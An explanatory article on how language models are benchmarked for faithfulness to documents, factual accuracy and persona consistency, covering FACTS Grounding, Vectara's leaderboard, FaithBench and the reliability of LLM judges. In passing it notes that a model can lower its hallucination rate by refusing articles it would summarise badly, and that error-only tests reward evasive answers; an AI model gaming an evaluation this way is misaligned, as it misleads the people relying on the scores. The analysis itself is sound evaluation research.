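# Benchmarks for factual faithfulness and persona consistency in language models

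## Three things an answer can be checked against

A language model is a program that generates text one fragment at a time, and it generates false sentences as fluently as true ones. Researchers measure how often a model goes wrong by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks test whether the model's answers agree with a document it receives or with facts about the world. Others test whether it keeps to a *persona*, an identity that a user or developer assigns to it, such as a profession, an invented person or a character from a novel.

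An answer can meet one of the following standards and fail another, so each needs its own name. *Faithfulness* means that the answer agrees with a source supplied to the model, whether or not the source is true. *Factuality* means that it agrees with the real world. *Persona adherence* means that it fits the assigned persona's facts, traits and manner. *Self-consistency* means that the model's own statements don't contradict one another, which can be checked without an outside reference.

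The common word for a factual failure, *hallucination*, blurs these distinctions. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone who studies open-ended question answering would accept it. Liu and colleagues want every test to state the reference world that determines what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between sources. An answer then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world. A claim that the reference world leaves open gets the label "unknown".

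Other papers define hallucination differently. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts anything in a summary that the document does not support, even if it is true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts disagreement with either the input or the model's training data. Under that definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is now wrong, but it matches the training data. If a user gives the model a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and the model answers "Paris", the answer is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. In general, it is safest to read "hallucination" as a claim without the support that the test requires. A *grounded* claim is one that the named source,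 whether a document, a citation or the conversation, does support.

### The keeper and the leaflet

Suppose a developer instructs a model to play Edwin Marsh, a gruff, widowed lighthouse keeper at Carrow Point in 1890. The model also gets a leaflet about the station, in which a misprint dates the granite tower to 1874 instead of 1847. A visitor asks Marsh when the tower was built.

| Reply | Faithfulness (leaflet) | Factuality (world) | Persona adherence (Marsh) |
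|---|---|---|---|
| "They raised her in 1874, sir." | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| "They raised her in 1847, sir." | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "The masons left a flask of rum under the first stone." | Fail: no support | No record either way | Pass |
| "As an AI model, I can confirm that the tower is granite." | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The correct year can only have come from *parametric knowledge*, which is what the model recalls from training without documents or search. Whether the model should use that knowledge here depends on the use. A firm whose assistant answers from a contract wants answers that match the contract, while a museum would rather have the right year. A direct answer about the date can't match both the leaflet and the facts. Some benchmarks deliberately create such conflicts, using false sources or characters who could not know the answer.

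The flask of rum is harder to score because the leaflet neither supports nor contradicts it. Summarisation researchers usually call such a claim an *extrinsic* hallucination, and call a claim that contradicts the source *intrinsic*. (Bang and colleagues instead use "extrinsic" for disagreement with the training data.) The rum would pass a test that checks only for contradictions but fail one that requires support, even though it is probably the best of the four lines as fiction.

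Marsh could also dodge the question. "Old enough, sir, and she'll outlast the pair of us" is in character and contradicts nothing. This is *evasion*, an answer too vague, short or irrelevant to be found wrong. A test that counts only errors rewards evasion, so *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026), a method for interrogating simulated people, also scores how often the model gives a substantive reply.

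Self-consistency has no column in the table because checking it requires at least two statements. A model that answers "1874" and, three questions later, "1847" has contradicted itself, though each answer passes one of the factual checks. A model that always presents itself as an AI is self-consistent, but it isn't playing Marsh. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) score consistency with the persona and self-consistency separately in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. For *prompt-to-line consistency*, a judge compares each line with the persona description, and the score is the share of lines that agree. For *line-to-line consistency*, the judge compares each line with every earlier line by the same speaker, and the line fails if it contradicts any of them.

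Researchers also differ on how much of a persona to score. Kim and colleagues count only asserted content such as age, occupation and region, arguing that real people change their tone with the setting. Under that rule, Marsh could lose his gruffness and still get full marks, although persona adherence in the wider sense includes it.

### The parts of a test

Every benchmark of this kind combines prompts, reference material, a unit of scoring and a scorer. The prompts are what the model receives, such as a question, a document to summarise, a persona description or several turns of conversation. The reference material is whatever the answer has to agree with. For Marsh, it could be the leaflet, the building records or the persona description. A scorer who has only the leaflet cannot detect the misprint.

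A reply's score depends on the unit being scored. The reply "They raised her in 1874, sir, of good granite, and the masons left rum under the first stone" contains three *atomic claims* (single checkable statements), and the leaflet supports two of them. The reply is two-thirds faithful when scored claim by claim, but it fails when scored as a whole. If scores are averaged over a long dialogue, its error may have little effect on the result.

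Splitting a summary into claims doesn't reliably make it easier to score, either. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested two sizes of MiniCheck, a program that checks summaries against articles, on four sets of summaries with human labels. The score was the share of correct verdicts, with good and bad summaries given equal weight. Checking claim by claim instead of whole summaries raised the small version's score from 62.5% to 68.8% but lowered the large version's from 73.5% to 71.2%.

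MiniCheck is a *detector*, a smaller model trained to classify whether a source supports a text. The alternatives are human annotators and an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted to score another model's answers. Human judgments are the standard, but they are slow to collect. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators read each of 2,500 article-summary pairs, and *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which high agreement required up to eight annotators per summary. Abdulhai and colleagues chose an LLM judge for their personas because they expected trained classifiers to miss subtler contradictions.

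### Natural language inference

The older automatic scorer, still in wide use, is a classifier for *natural language inference* (NLI). It takes two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. If the premise is the leaflet's sentence about the tower, "The tower is stone" is an entailment, "The tower dates from 1847" is a contradiction, and the claim about the flask of rum is neutral. To use the classifier as a detector, a researcher enters the source as the premise and the model's answer as the hypothesis, and treats a low probability of entailment as a warning.

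Laban and colleagues report that an off-the-shelf entailment classifier at first reached only 52% accuracy at telling consistent summaries from inconsistent ones, barely better than chance. They attributed this to length, because the classifiers had learned from pairs of single sentences and researchers were giving them whole articles. In one example, the classifier put the probability that an article entailed a three-sentence summary at 0.91, although the article did not support the last sentence. Laban and colleagues then split both texts into sentences, scored every pair, and kept each summary sentence's highest score. The first two sentences scored 0.98 and 0.99, but the unsupported one scored 0.04, which lowered the summary's average to 0.67.

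Newer classifiers still have trouble with long documents. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) built an NLI detector that runs on a laptop. At first they gave it only 800 characters of each source, though the median document to be summarised had 3,458. Given one bad summary and one good one, the detector ranked the bad one as more suspect about 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. Scoring each summary sentence against every part of the document raised that to 68%, but took roughly twenty times as many classifier runs.

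Entailment also has a loophole. Maynez and colleagues point out that a summariser gets full marks for copying the article's first sentence, because any article entails the sentences it contains.

### Scoring the scorer

Detectors and judges make mistakes, so researchers compare their verdicts with human labels. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels, is misleading when most answers are good. Suppose people label 90 of 100 answers as grounded and 10 as not grounded. A detector that passes every answer is 90% accurate but catches none of the bad ones. Another detector catches 8 of the 10 bad answers but is only 80% accurate, because it also wrongly flags 18 of the 90 good ones.

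| Detector | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90% | 50% | 47% |
| Flags 26 answers, 8 of them bad | 80% | 80% | 66% |

*Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the recall for each class, where recall is the share of a class that the detector labels correctly. A detector that passes every answer labels all of the good answers correctly and none of the bad ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The detector with 26 flags correctly labels 72 of the 90 good answers and 8 of the 10 bad ones. Its recall is 80% for each class, so its balanced accuracy is also 80%.

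*Macro-F1* also uses precision, the share of a detector's verdicts for a class that are right. The F1 of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores. Only 8 of the 26 flags are right, so precision for the bad answers is 31%, and their F1 is 44%. F1 for the good answers is 88%, so macro-F1 is 66%.

Opitz (2024) proves in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that macro-F1 depends on how common each class is, while balanced accuracy, which the paper calls macro recall, does not. If the same detector judged 50 good and 50 bad answers with the same error rates, its macro-F1 would rise from 66% to 80%. Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because the share of consistent summaries in their six datasets ranged from 6% to 91%. Opitz also warns that some papers use "macro-F1" for the harmonic mean of average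 precision and average recall, which would give the detector 71% on the original 100 answers.

F1 for the bad class alone is even easier to misread. In Faujdar and Kadvani's summarisation test, BERTScore, a measure of textual similarity, got the highest such score, 0.658. It flagged 99% of the bad summaries because it flagged nearly every summary, and its accuracy was 49.4%.

### Two lines of work

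The factual and persona benchmarks grew out of different products. For the factual benchmarks, the product was a text that stands in for another text, such as a translation or a summary. According to Liu and colleagues, hallucination originally meant a machine translation unrelated to its source sentence. Summarisation researchers then took up a closely related notion.

Maynez and colleagues had annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems and by the BBC's own journalists. More than 70% of the systems' summaries contained something the article did not support, as did 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, often because the journalist had added true background. The best system's summaries were faithful 26.9% of the time, or 34.7% if true additions are accepted. Maynez and colleagues concluded that true additions are acceptable when they make a better summary.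 A year later, Laban and colleagues counted every addition as an inconsistency, partly because so few of the systems' additions were true. Commercial testing has tended towards the strict rule. For example, the software company Vectara, whose public leaderboard Tamber and colleagues describe, prompts models for summaries that keep strictly to the passage.

In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) wanted to build chatbots that people would enjoy talking to, and saw the lack of a steady personality as one reason existing ones were dull. They paid online workers to write 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each, such as "I am an artist" and "I have four children". Other workers, in random pairs, each played a persona and tried to get to know their partner. The resulting dataset, PersonaChat, holds 162,064 utterances in 10,907 dialogues. Its automatic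 scores measured how well a model predicted the next utterance, for instance by picking the real one from a list that included 19 decoys. None directly measured whether a reply contradicted the persona.

*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) uses natural language inference to detect two kinds of contradiction: with a speaker's earlier line and with the speaker's persona. Its opening example is a chatbot that says it is a lawyer and, when asked again, says it is a doctor. Annotators reduced each persona sentence in PersonaChat to a triple such as (i, have_pet, dog). Sentences with the same triple count as entailing each other, and swapping one element, such as "short" for "tall", produces a contradiction. This method produced about 310,000 training pairs.

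Here too, a classifier trained on other material did poorly. One trained on sentences from image captions labelled 47% of the carefully checked test pairs correctly, compared with 92% for the best one trained on the new dialogue pairs. Welleck and colleagues then used the dialogue classifier to rank contradictory replies lower among a chatbot's candidates. On a test set about things the speaker has, the share of cases where a contradiction ranked first fell from 32.5% to 9.0%.

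Persona consistency benchmarks check an answer against the persona description, not against facts about the world. "I have four children" is correct if the description includes it. *MoCoRP* (2025) still lists Dialogue NLI, along with a later contradiction dataset named DECODE, among the resources for making dialogue systems consistent. The products have changed more than the datasets. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes game characters, tutors and companions, and a shift from copying how a character talks to modelling the character's personality, memory and decisions.

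## FACTS Grounding: staying within a supplied document

FACTS Grounding measures faithfulness to a document under the strict rule, so a true claim that the document doesn't support still counts as an error. Google DeepMind (2024) launched the benchmark in December 2024 with a leaderboard on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning datasets and competitions. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. A year later, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts but replaced the judges for version 2, which they describe in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Both papers report a "factuality score", but the judges check each answer against the document rather than against outside facts.

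### What the model receives

Each of the 1,719 test items consists of a system instruction, a document and a request. The system instruction, which a developer places before the user's message, restricts the model to the supplied text. Documents can contain up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), or roughly 24,000 English words, but most are much shorter, and the average is 2,500 tokens. The request is meant to require a long answer.

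In one public item, the document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows. The user mentions a sister in New York, then asks how such robots work and how they might affect the people who do the job now. Another item pairs a legal text about federal marijuana prosecutions with the question "What did the first circuit conclude?"

Outside contractors wrote the prompts, using web documents from fields such as finance, medicine, law and retail. The tasks are question answering, summarising and rewriting. Jacovi and colleagues told the contractors to avoid requests that required creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge, and questions about an author's tone or intent. They then checked every item by hand and removed the remaining creative-writing tasks.

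Persona therefore plays no part in the test. A few system instructions specify a style, such as a professional and formal tone, but the judges probably never score it. The judge prompts that Jacovi and colleagues published have slots for the user's request, the document and the answer, but not for the system instruction. If the document were the lighthouse leaflet, an answer that repeated the misprinted "1874" would pass regardless of its tone.

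Since the documents come from the web, models may have seen them in training. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the requests are new and that every leading model has trained on web text. This also matters less than in a quiz, because a model gains little from having memorised a document that is already in the prompt.

### From verdicts to a score

A judge passes or fails the whole answer, depending on whether the prompt supports every claim that needs support. Greetings, opinions and disclaimers need no support. In version 1, two of the three judges had instructions to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or exempt, and to quote the passage behind each "supported" or "contradictory" label.

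Judging whole answers avoids extracting individual claims, which can give inconsistent results. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that two scoring runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. But one unsupported claim fails the whole answer, so longer answers are more likely to fail. Suppose the document supports 98% of a model's claims and the errors occur at random. An answer with ten claims then passes 82% of the time, and an answer with forty claims passes 45% of the time.

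Version 2 has two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Each judge's score for a model is the share of the model's answers that the judge passes. The benchmark averages the two scores, so an answer that only one judge passes counts as half a pass.

The judge models also check whether each answer addresses the request, because scoring grounding alone would reward evasion. An answer that doesn't address the request is *ineligible* and counts as inaccurate, however well grounded it is. In an example from both papers, the document is a company's annual report and the user asks for the main reasons that revenue fell in the third quarter. The model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports this answer, but the answer gives no reasons for the fall.

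A benchmark's results can depend heavily on how it scores answers with no checkable claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a method named FAITH had a precision (the share of claims that the evidence supports) of 0.101 on one dataset when such answers scored zero, and 0.781 when they were excluded. The difference implies that about seven in eight of FAITH's answers contained no checkable claims.

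The eligibility check in FACTS Grounding is a weak filter. Version 1 disqualified an answer only if all three judges found a major problem with it. These disqualifications lowered scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the top two models. On 450 answers with human labels, the judges' macro-F1 for eligibility was only 55 to 61. The published error rates suggest that each judge missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible answers. If so, the three judges can have agreed on at most a fifth of them. Jacovi and colleagues defend the lenient rule as a way to remove the worst answers while keeping the focus on grounding.

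### Do the judges agree with people?

Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges on 320 answers that people had rated. The published precision and recall imply that the raters found 252 answers grounded and 68 ungrounded, and can also be used to calculate how many mistakes each judge made. The table adds a hypothetical judge that labels every answer grounded.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly failed (of 252) | Accuracy | F1, ungrounded | Macro-F1 |
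|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "grounded" | 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 10 | 3 | 80.9% | 24.7 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 20 | 29 | 75.9% | 34.2 | 59.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 19 | 54 | 67.8% | 27.0 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 33 | 42 | 75.9% | 46.2 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 46 | 69 | 71.6% | 50.3 | 65.2 |

The two current judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, are less accurate than a judge that passes every answer, though their macro-F1 is about 21 points higher. They find ungrounded answers but also fail many grounded ones. Human raters agree with 44% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failing verdicts and 40% of GPT-5's, so a single verdict is poor evidence of whether an answer is grounded.

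Averages over many answers are more useful, because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel. The human raters passed 78.8% of the 320 answers. The three judges of version 1 would have passed 85.9% on average, which is 7.1 points too high, and the two judges of version 2 pass 70.3%, which is 8.5 points too low.

The difference in strictness probably explains most of the fall in scores between the versions. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, which collects scores for the original benchmark, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%. The model scored 69.9% on the same prompts in version 2. That drop of 15.4 points almost exactly matches the difference in strictness on the 320 test answers. For the same reason, the 2024 results cannot be compared with version 2 scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash led those results with 83.6%, and OpenAI's o1-preview came last of nine with 61.7%.

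The judges' error rates also limit what can be concluded from a version 2 score. If those rates were the same for every model, a model would score 78% if all its answers were grounded and 42% if none were, before any disqualifications. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, so either the judges' error rates differ from model to model or the eligibility check removed many of o3's answers. The published margins of about two points are the size expected from the limited number of prompts alone, so they don't account for the judges' mistakes. A gap of three or four points between two models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

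Cheng and colleagues also chose the judges using the same 320 answers, which tends to inflate the winners' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt came within half a point of the winners on macro-F1. Version 1's three judges had reached a macro-F1 of about 70 on the 402 answers that Jacovi and colleagues used to choose their prompts, but scored between 53 and 60 on the later set of 320. The later answers may be harder to judge, but a judge's score on one set doesn't guarantee its score on the next.

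Some of the disagreement may come from the raters rather than the judges. Whether a document supports a loose paraphrase is often debatable, and neither FACTS paper reports how often two people agree. In *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a hallucination benchmark for models that process audio, the judge agreed with people only 4.2 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. The largest improvement came from giving the judge a reference rubric for each question. The FACTS Grounding judges have no such rubric and work from the document alone.

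### The FACTS suite and its average

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) put Grounding version 2 alongside three new tests:

- **Parametric** has 2,104 short trivia questions, which the model answers from memory. Wikipedia contains every answer, and five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) had all failed each question.
- **Search** has 1,884 questions that usually take several steps to answer. Every model uses the same web search tool.
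- **Multimodal** has 1,522 questions about images. An answer must cover the essential facts on a list that people wrote, and must not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge.

The *FACTS Score* is the unweighted average of a model's accuracies on the four tests. The table shows the scores, in percent, of seven of the fifteen models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

| Model | FACTS Score | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal |
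|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 | 41.5 |

A model can clearly be much better at answering from a supplied document than from memory, or the reverse. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are less than two points apart on the overall FACTS Score, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on Grounding and 30.7% on Parametric, while o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. A firm working from contracts should therefore choose a different model from a museum with no documents to supply, and the average wouldn't help either of them decide. Even with the doubts about the judges, the 34-point gap on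 Grounding is hard to attribute to noise, though a systematic difference in how the judges treat o3's style of answer could account for part of it.

Parametric counts a refusal to answer as a miss, so a low score can reflect either a lack of knowledge or caution about answering. Caution doesn't explain the gap on this test, since o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5.1%. It does matter for GPT-5 mini, which declined 67.6%. When GPT-5 mini answered, it was right 49.6% of the time, compared with 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose Parametric score is almost twice as high.

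The average FACTS Score can also rise while the Grounding score falls. Gemini 3 Pro's FACTS Score was 6.7 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, thanks to gains of about 20 points on Search and 13 on Parametric, but its Grounding score fell from 74.2% to 69.0%. Google DeepMind's announcement highlighted the gains and showed the fall only in the table of scores. The judges are noisy enough that the fall may not be real, but the higher FACTS Score is no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro keeps to a document better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

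The latest available standings are from 25 March 2026, when The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards, listed the leaders on Kaggle. Newer models have come out in the several months since.

| Test | Leader in March 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Score | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.71% |
| Grounding | GPT-5.2 | 76.17% |
| Parametric | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.93% |
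| Search | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.56% |
| Multimodal | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.86% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's leading FACTS Score of 67.71% is lower than the 68.8% that Cheng and colleagues reported for Gemini 3 Pro, and the newsletter doesn't explain why. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beat Gemini 3 Pro's published scores on both Search and Parametric, so for its average to be lower, its Grounding and Multimodal scores must add up to almost nine points less than Gemini 3 Pro's. The model with the highest average again did not have the highest Grounding score.

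### Google as author and contestant

Google designed the benchmark, chose the judges and enters its own models, which took the top two places on the FACTS Score in December 2025. Cheng and colleagues describe several safeguards. About half the prompts are private, so developers can't train on them. Kaggle owns the private prompts and runs all the tests. Grounding uses judges from two companies because models tend to favour their own answers.

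The private prompts are an obstacle for other companies, but they are one for Google only if the people who train Gemini have no access to what their colleagues produced. Kaggle isn't independent of Google either. VentureBeat describes it as Google's data science unit. Meg Risdal, a co-author of the suite's paper, is identified as Kaggle's product lead in Aaron and Risdal's *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle*.

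Having two judges helps, though perhaps less than it appears to. In version 1, Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Differences in strictness were much larger. On the public prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 85.3% of GPT-4o's answers, while GPT-4o passed only 70.7% of its own. Averaging the judges' scores deals with strictness well, because every model gets the same mix of strict and lenient marking, but it only reduces the effect of judges' bias towards their own company's models, and does so unevenly. Version 1 had judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Version 2 dropped Anthropic's, so Google and OpenAI each have a judge on the panel and their competitors have none. Readers also can't check whether Gemini 2.5 Flash marks Gemini models more leniently than GPT-5 does, because Cheng and colleagues report only the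 average of the two judges' scores for Grounding, whereas the earlier paper gave each judge's scores separately.

The other text-only tests in the suite use only Google models as judges, with Gemini 2.5 Pro grading Parametric and Gemini 2.0 Flash grading Search. This is less worrying than it would be for Grounding, since the judge only has to compare a short answer with a known correct one. For Parametric, Cheng and colleagues tried a panel that added o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and the ranking of the tested models did not change.

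Gemini models also helped to select the questions. For Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search drafted each answer, and the team kept a question only if Wikipedia supported the draft. This could favour questions that suit Gemini, although three people then checked every answer. For Search, the team removed any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which probably puts that model at a disadvantage.

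None of this is evidence that Google has tilted the results, and an OpenAI model led Grounding in March 2026. The best check would be for an outside group to run the same models on the 860 public Grounding prompts, which are free to download, using judges from companies that aren't competing and having people rate a sample of each model's answers. The human ratings would also show whether o3 really strays from its documents so often or whether the judges score its writing style unusually harshly.

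## Vectara's leaderboard and FaithBench: errors in summaries

Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard, which has run since 2023, tests only summarising, whereas FACTS Grounding also includes other tasks. Every model summarises the same articles, and a detector checks each summary against its article. Tamber and colleagues report that the leaderboard covered more than 130 models by 2025. It probably helped that a small detector is much cheaper to run than a panel of LLM judges.

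### How a summary gets its score

The detector is the *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model* (HHEM), named after Simon Hughes, who led its development. It takes an article and a summary and gives the summary a score from 0 to 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, and a model's *hallucination rate* is the percentage of its summaries that do.

Vectara's prompt applies the strict rule on added material and also forbids inferences. The summary must keep the passage's tone and be no more than 20% of its length, or about ten words for the shortest articles. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model that only copied from the passage would still avoid hallucinations.

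The prompt gives the model a fixed sentence to decline with if the text is unreadable or too thin to summarise. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports the share of articles that the model did summarise as its *answer rate*. The two numbers have to be read together, because a model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing articles it would have summarised badly. Vectara's chart of the best 25 models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%. A model could still refuse 386 of the current articles and qualify, which is more than the roughly 255 bad summaries that a hallucination rate of 3.3% corresponds to.

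### The harder articles of late 2025

The original test had 1,000 short articles, with a median length of about 217 words, from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. By August 2025, the best models made errors in about 1% of their summaries, according to a copy of the leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. With 1,000 articles, the margin of error at that rate is about 0.6 percentage points either way, so the order of the top models meant little.

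In late 2025 Vectara replaced the articles with 7,731 new ones of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and sport. It classed about half as low in complexity, such as a news feature about panic attacks, and the rest as high, such as a manual explaining how a chip's pins determine how a device starts up. Models generally hallucinated more on the new articles than on the old ones. Hallucination rates were higher on complex articles than on simple ones and tended to rise with article length.

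Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, 3.3%. Google's new flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. The margin of sampling error is now below one percentage point for both models, so chance can't explain the gap, but a systematic error in the detector could.

The figures above date from the leaderboard's launch and omit every model released since. According to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's profile of Vectara's public repository, the repository was last updated on 11 May 2026, and the leaderboard now uses HHEM-2.3, a commercial version of the detector.

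### FaithBench and the "benign" label

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had people label summaries from the original leaderboard to test how well detectors recognise errors. To find hard cases, they ran five detectors, including an open version of HHEM, and looked for articles on which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of ten summaries. After they removed articles with garbled text or specialised sports vocabulary, 75 remained, each with one summary from each of ten models, for a total of 750 summaries.

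Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the suspect passages in each summary and gave each passage one of three labels:

- **Unwanted**: the article contradicts the claim, or the claim has no support in either the article or world knowledge.
- **Benign**: the article doesn't support the claim, but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, and a reader would accept or welcome it.
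- **Questionable**: people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.

A summary with no marked passages is *consistent*.

Suppose the lighthouse leaflet mentions that the Queen visited Carrow Point in 1851, and a summary says "Queen Victoria". The name is correct and helpful, but it isn't in the leaflet. Adding it would probably count as benign in FaithBench, but it violates the leaderboard's strict rule.

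Benign claims are hard to score because the article alone isn't enough to classify them. The scorer first has to decide whether the article implies the claim, which would make the summary consistent. If it doesn't, the scorer needs outside knowledge to check whether the claim is true, and then has to guess whether a reader would mind the addition. The annotators found this difficult too. Bao and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.749 when annotators' labels were grouped as consistent or unwanted, and 0.679 when benign was added as a third category. These figures come from a second round, after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

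The label can also change which model looks best. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that any annotator had assigned to any part of it. On that basis Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third place among the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, with 48% of its summaries affected. When questionable and benign ones counted as well, its rate was 82.7% and it came seventh. Sixteen of its 75 summaries had nothing worse than a benign addition. (The rates themselves are high because the articles were chosen to be difficult, so they are no guide to ordinary use.)

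Studies differ in how they treat the "benign" and "questionable" labels when testing detectors. Bao and colleagues counted benign summaries as passes and questionable ones as failures. Tamber and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, excluded both from their main comparison and used the label that most annotators supported. For their leaderboard, they counted both as failures.

### How the detectors did

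Bao and colleagues tested hallucination detectors against FaithBench's labels. The best detector, RAGAS, reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, where guessing gets 50%. RAGAS splits a summary into claims and has an LLM, here GPT-4o, check each one. The commercial HHEM-2.1 reached 55.3% and the open version 52.0%. For nine of thirteen detectors, more than 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had labelled consistent.

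The test is easier without the benign and questionable summaries, and the best *zero-shot* judge (an LLM given instructions but no labelled examples) then reached 68.8%. Tamber and colleagues ran the same methods on three other sets of human-labelled summaries. AggreFact contains summaries by older summarising programs, RAGTruth contains summaries by early chat models, and TofuEval contains summaries of meetings. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent.

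| Method | FaithBench | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 52.6 | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 66.7 | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompt from earlier research | 62.5 | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 |
| o3-mini, FACTS Grounding prompt | 68.8 | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 |

The first column understates HHEM's usual accuracy. Bao and colleagues used HHEM's disagreements with other detectors to pick the articles, so the test has an unusually large share of summaries that HHEM gets wrong. The other columns are a better guide, but the scores there are still modest. HHEM-2.1-Open reached only 64.4% on RAGTruth, although its training data included other examples from the same collection. But it has just 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and beat some LLM judges many times its size.

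Vectara's announcement of HHEM 2.1 says that the model outperforms GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 at detecting hallucinations. FaithBench's results don't support this for GPT-4. GPT-4-Turbo reached 56.0% with a simple prompt and 53.6% with the longer prompt from FACTS Grounding, compared with 55.3% for the commercial HHEM-2.1.

### FaithJudge and its dependence on human labels

Tamber and colleagues then added human-annotated examples to the LLM judge's prompt, a method they call *FaithJudge*. For each FaithBench summary, the prompt included the nine other summaries of the same article, with the passages that people had marked in them and the labels they chose. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. The judge flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones.

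FaithJudge still handled benign summaries inconsistently, passing 50 of the 84 and flagging 34. When Tamber and colleagues added "benign" as a third verdict, FaithJudge correctly applied it to only 10 of the 84. If benign and questionable summaries count as failures, FaithJudge's balanced accuracy is 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for the zero-shot judge.

Much of the improvement seems to come from article-specific information. Models that summarise the same text tend to make mistakes in the same places, so a note on one model's mistake helps the judge recognise similar mistakes by other models. If an annotator has noted that the leaflet never names the Queen, the judge can use that note to check every summary of the leaflet, though not summaries of other articles. Tamber and colleagues also found that the judge caught more hallucinations when they gave it more annotated examples for the same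 article.

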